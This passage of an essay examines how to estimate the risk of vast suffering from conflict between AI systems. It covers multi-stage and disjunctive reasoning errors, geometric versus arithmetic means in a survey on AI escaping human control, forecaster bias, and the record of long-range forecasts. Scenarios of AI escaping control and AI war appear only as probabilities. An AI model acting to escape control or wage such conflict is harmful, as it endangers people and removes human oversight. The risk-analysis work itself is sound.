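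One of Yudkowsky's examples was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. This seems fair, since one famous mistake about an election doesn't show that long chains are usually wrong. But another participant doubted that anyone could condition properly on about 30 steps. If the early steps went well against the odds, cryonics would probably have become a large and successful industry, which would change nearly all the later probabilities.

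*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake, which can occur in arguments that list many ways for something to happen. Suppose someone lists 20 independent routes to vast suffering and gives each a 1% chance, because a smaller number would feel overconfident. The chance that at least one happens is 18%. If each route really has a 0.1% chance, that chance is only 2%.

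Detailed stories can push estimates up too. People sometimes judge a specific story more likely than a general outcome that includes it, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* gives the example that Joe Biden's removal from office followed by Kamala Harris becoming president can't be more likely than Harris becoming president by any route. Similarly, an AI war over an asteroid belt with a billion hostages can't be more likely than an AI war of any kind, though it may be easier to picture.

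### How to average the answers

Someone who finds the higher and lower sets equally plausible might average their results to get a single number. The arithmetic mean (half the sum) is about 2%. The geometric mean (the square root of the product) is about 0.05%, roughly 40 times lower. If the lower result fell to zero, the arithmetic mean would hardly change but the geometric mean would be zero.

A similar choice caused a dispute about the risk that AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates asked 42 people to estimate the probability of each of six steps leading to such a catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. Bates then used a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had applied to alien civilisations. A program picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About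 half the results were below 3%, while about 5% were at 50% or higher. Bates's headline figure was the geometric mean of all the results, 1.6%.

Many results were low because they came from multiplying the probabilities of several steps. One low probability makes the product low, and a high one elsewhere can't compensate. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves this unchanged.

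If the probability of each of the four conditions of AI conflict can come from either set of estimates independently, there are 16 equally likely results. Thirteen of them are 0.27% or lower, but their arithmetic mean is 0.45% because 4.05% and 1.35% are so much larger than the rest. If whoever is right about one condition is right about all of them, each set stays together and the arithmetic mean is 2%. The geometric mean is 0.05% in both cases.

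A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* objected that the geometric mean is a bad guide to action. Suppose pressing a button either wins $80 or loses $20, and a coin toss decides whether the chance of winning is 1% or 49%. The overall chance of winning is 25%, so pressing the button gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a chance of only about 9%, which would imply an average loss of $11. The commenter accepted the geometric mean for combining several experts' forecasts, but not for one person's uncertainty about which situation they are in. The arithmetic mean of Bates's simulated results was 9.65%, six times the headline figure.

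Bates had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and thought the spread of results mattered more than any average. Averaging very low and very high estimates can give a moderate risk even if the world is either very safe or very dangerous. Someone facing that uncertainty should try to find out which it is, instead of preparing for a moderate risk.

But the spread depends on how one divides the uncertainty. In another of the commenter's examples, a 10% risk can be split into equal chances that the risk is 9.9% or 10.1%, or into a 10% chance that it is 99.1% and a 90% chance that it is 0.1%. Bates's figure was also sensitive to a few answers. When he removed outliers, including the lowest tenth of the answers, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

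*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay on the same choice, argues for the arithmetic mean when one model is roughly right and nobody knows which. It also shows that the geometric mean of odds can give inconsistent probabilities. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts assigns 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each event about 32.5%, so the total is less than 100%.

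Critics of the essay answered that the geometric method had done better on real forecasting questions. One critic described nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket seem worth buying. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) shows that, under certain assumptions, the geometric method matches what an ideal reasoner would conclude from other people's opinions.

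The arithmetic mean seems more suitable for AI conflict, because much of the disagreement is between two pictures of the future, one in which very capable systems settle almost all their disputes and one in which they don't. However, the result depends almost entirely on how much weight the higher set deserves. Reducing that weight from 50% to 10% lowers the mean from 2% to about 0.4%, and reducing it to 1% lowers the mean to about 0.04%.

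### Who makes the estimates

The people who study suffering from AI conflict are self-selected. In *AI alignment researchers may have a comparative advantage*, Lukas Gloor explains that he and others began working on s-risks because such outcomes would be overwhelmingly bad by their values. They then looked for the most likely and most severe ways these outcomes could happen. He acknowledges that this invites confirmation bias, since someone who searches for reasons a disaster might happen will probably find some.

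Studying only the scenarios that seem most likely can lead to the winner's curse, in which the highest-ranked options in a noisy comparison tend to be overestimated. Suppose 20 scenarios each have a 0.1% chance of happening, and researchers' estimates are at random either ten times too high or ten times too low. The scenarios at the top of their list will almost certainly be ones they put at 1%. If they study only those, they will start from an estimate ten times too high.

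In Bates's survey, the 14 people who considered themselves experts put the risk of catastrophe at 39.1% on average, compared with 23.2% for all 42 respondents. Bates attributes the difference to selection, because people who don't find AI worrying have little reason to become experts on its dangers. A commenter pointed to a 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, in which the lowest of the 44 estimates was 1.9%, above Bates's 1.6%.

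Specialists may also benefit from making their subject seem important. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) expected experts on nuclear proliferation to overpredict it for this reason. But they also thought prudent experts would avoid raising too many false alarms, which damage an expert's credibility.

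Sceptics have biases too. In conversation, 0.05% and 0.0006% both sound like zero, although one is more than 80 times the other. Some people avoid the subject because they find it distressing. Someone who concludes after an hour's thought that the risk is 1 in 100,000 will probably work on something else and never publish the number. Published opinions therefore probably lean towards concern, but a person's silence isn't good evidence that they have considered the risk and judged it to be low.

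### Answers to different questions

Some of the gap may come from forecasters' definitions and moral views rather than from what they expect to happen. A forecaster using the older definition of an s-risk could give the fourth condition 50%, while one using the stricter later definition could give it 10%, even if both expect the same wars. Different moral views can have a similar effect on estimates for outcomes worse than extinction.

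Time spans can matter even more, and Tetlock and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate how quickly risks accumulate. If AI conflict had a constant 0.01% chance per year of causing vast suffering, the total chance would be 0.1% over ten years and 9.5% over a thousand. The yearly chance probably wouldn't stay constant, but two people who agree on the chance for every year could still give estimates almost a hundredfold apart if one means the next decade and the other the next millennium.

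### Human wars as a starting point

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and use the frequency of the event in those cases as a first estimate. For conflict among AI systems, the answer depends heavily on which cases count as similar:

- The great powers fought two world wars between 1900 and 1950, or one every 25 years. That is about 4% per year.
- Rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949 without fighting a nuclear war. Laplace's rule of succession turns 77 years without one into a chance of 1 in 79, or about 1.3%, for the next year.
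- Large companies in countries with working courts have many disputes but hardly ever use violence against each other.

AI systems would have more in common with companies if they could reliably enforce agreements, and with great powers if they couldn't. Choosing a reference class therefore requires an opinion on whether AI systems will solve the commitment problem, which is much of what the forecasters already disagree about.

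Human wars are even weaker evidence about the other conditions. Every major war has caused suffering, but none has caused it on a cosmic scale, so the historical record would put the third condition at nearly 100% and the fourth at zero. Neither figure is a sensible estimate for wars between AI systems. Human wars can therefore provide a rough starting point for the probability of conflict, but not for the probability that it would cause vast suffering.

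### The record of long-range forecasts

Tetlock and colleagues studied forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. To give forecasters a fair chance, they asked which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. Both change slowly, and the researchers looked for events that happen in roughly 5–25% of cases over 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy declined faster on borders.

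*Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), a commentary, offers one possible explanation, which is that nuclear proliferation is technical enough that outsiders may miss important facts. AI conflict is technical too, so expertise might help there. However, nuclear experts could learn from countries that had already built a bomb, while there are no past wars between AI systems to study. Tetlock and colleagues also acknowledge that their study was small and rushed and used weak measures of expertise.

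The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* evaluates forecasts from the 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so their records don't show which group to trust on longer-range risks.

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, however. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models reached on three tests, and experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. This is a reason to distrust low estimates that depend on AI remaining weak for a long time, but it gives little reason to raise estimates of conflict among very capable systems, since they might also be better at avoiding it.

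*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in four months of discussion about extinction, neither group materially changed the other's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments. A few forum posts are therefore unlikely to settle the probability of suffering from AI conflict, a question that involves more steps and has less evidence.

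Forecasting suffering from AI conflict is harder than anything in these studies. Gloor points out that it means predicting what happens after transformative AI arrives, in a world that has already changed drastically, which is far beyond what research on superforecasters covers. The forecasts may also be impossible to check. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy examined past long-range forecasts and found many too imprecise to score.
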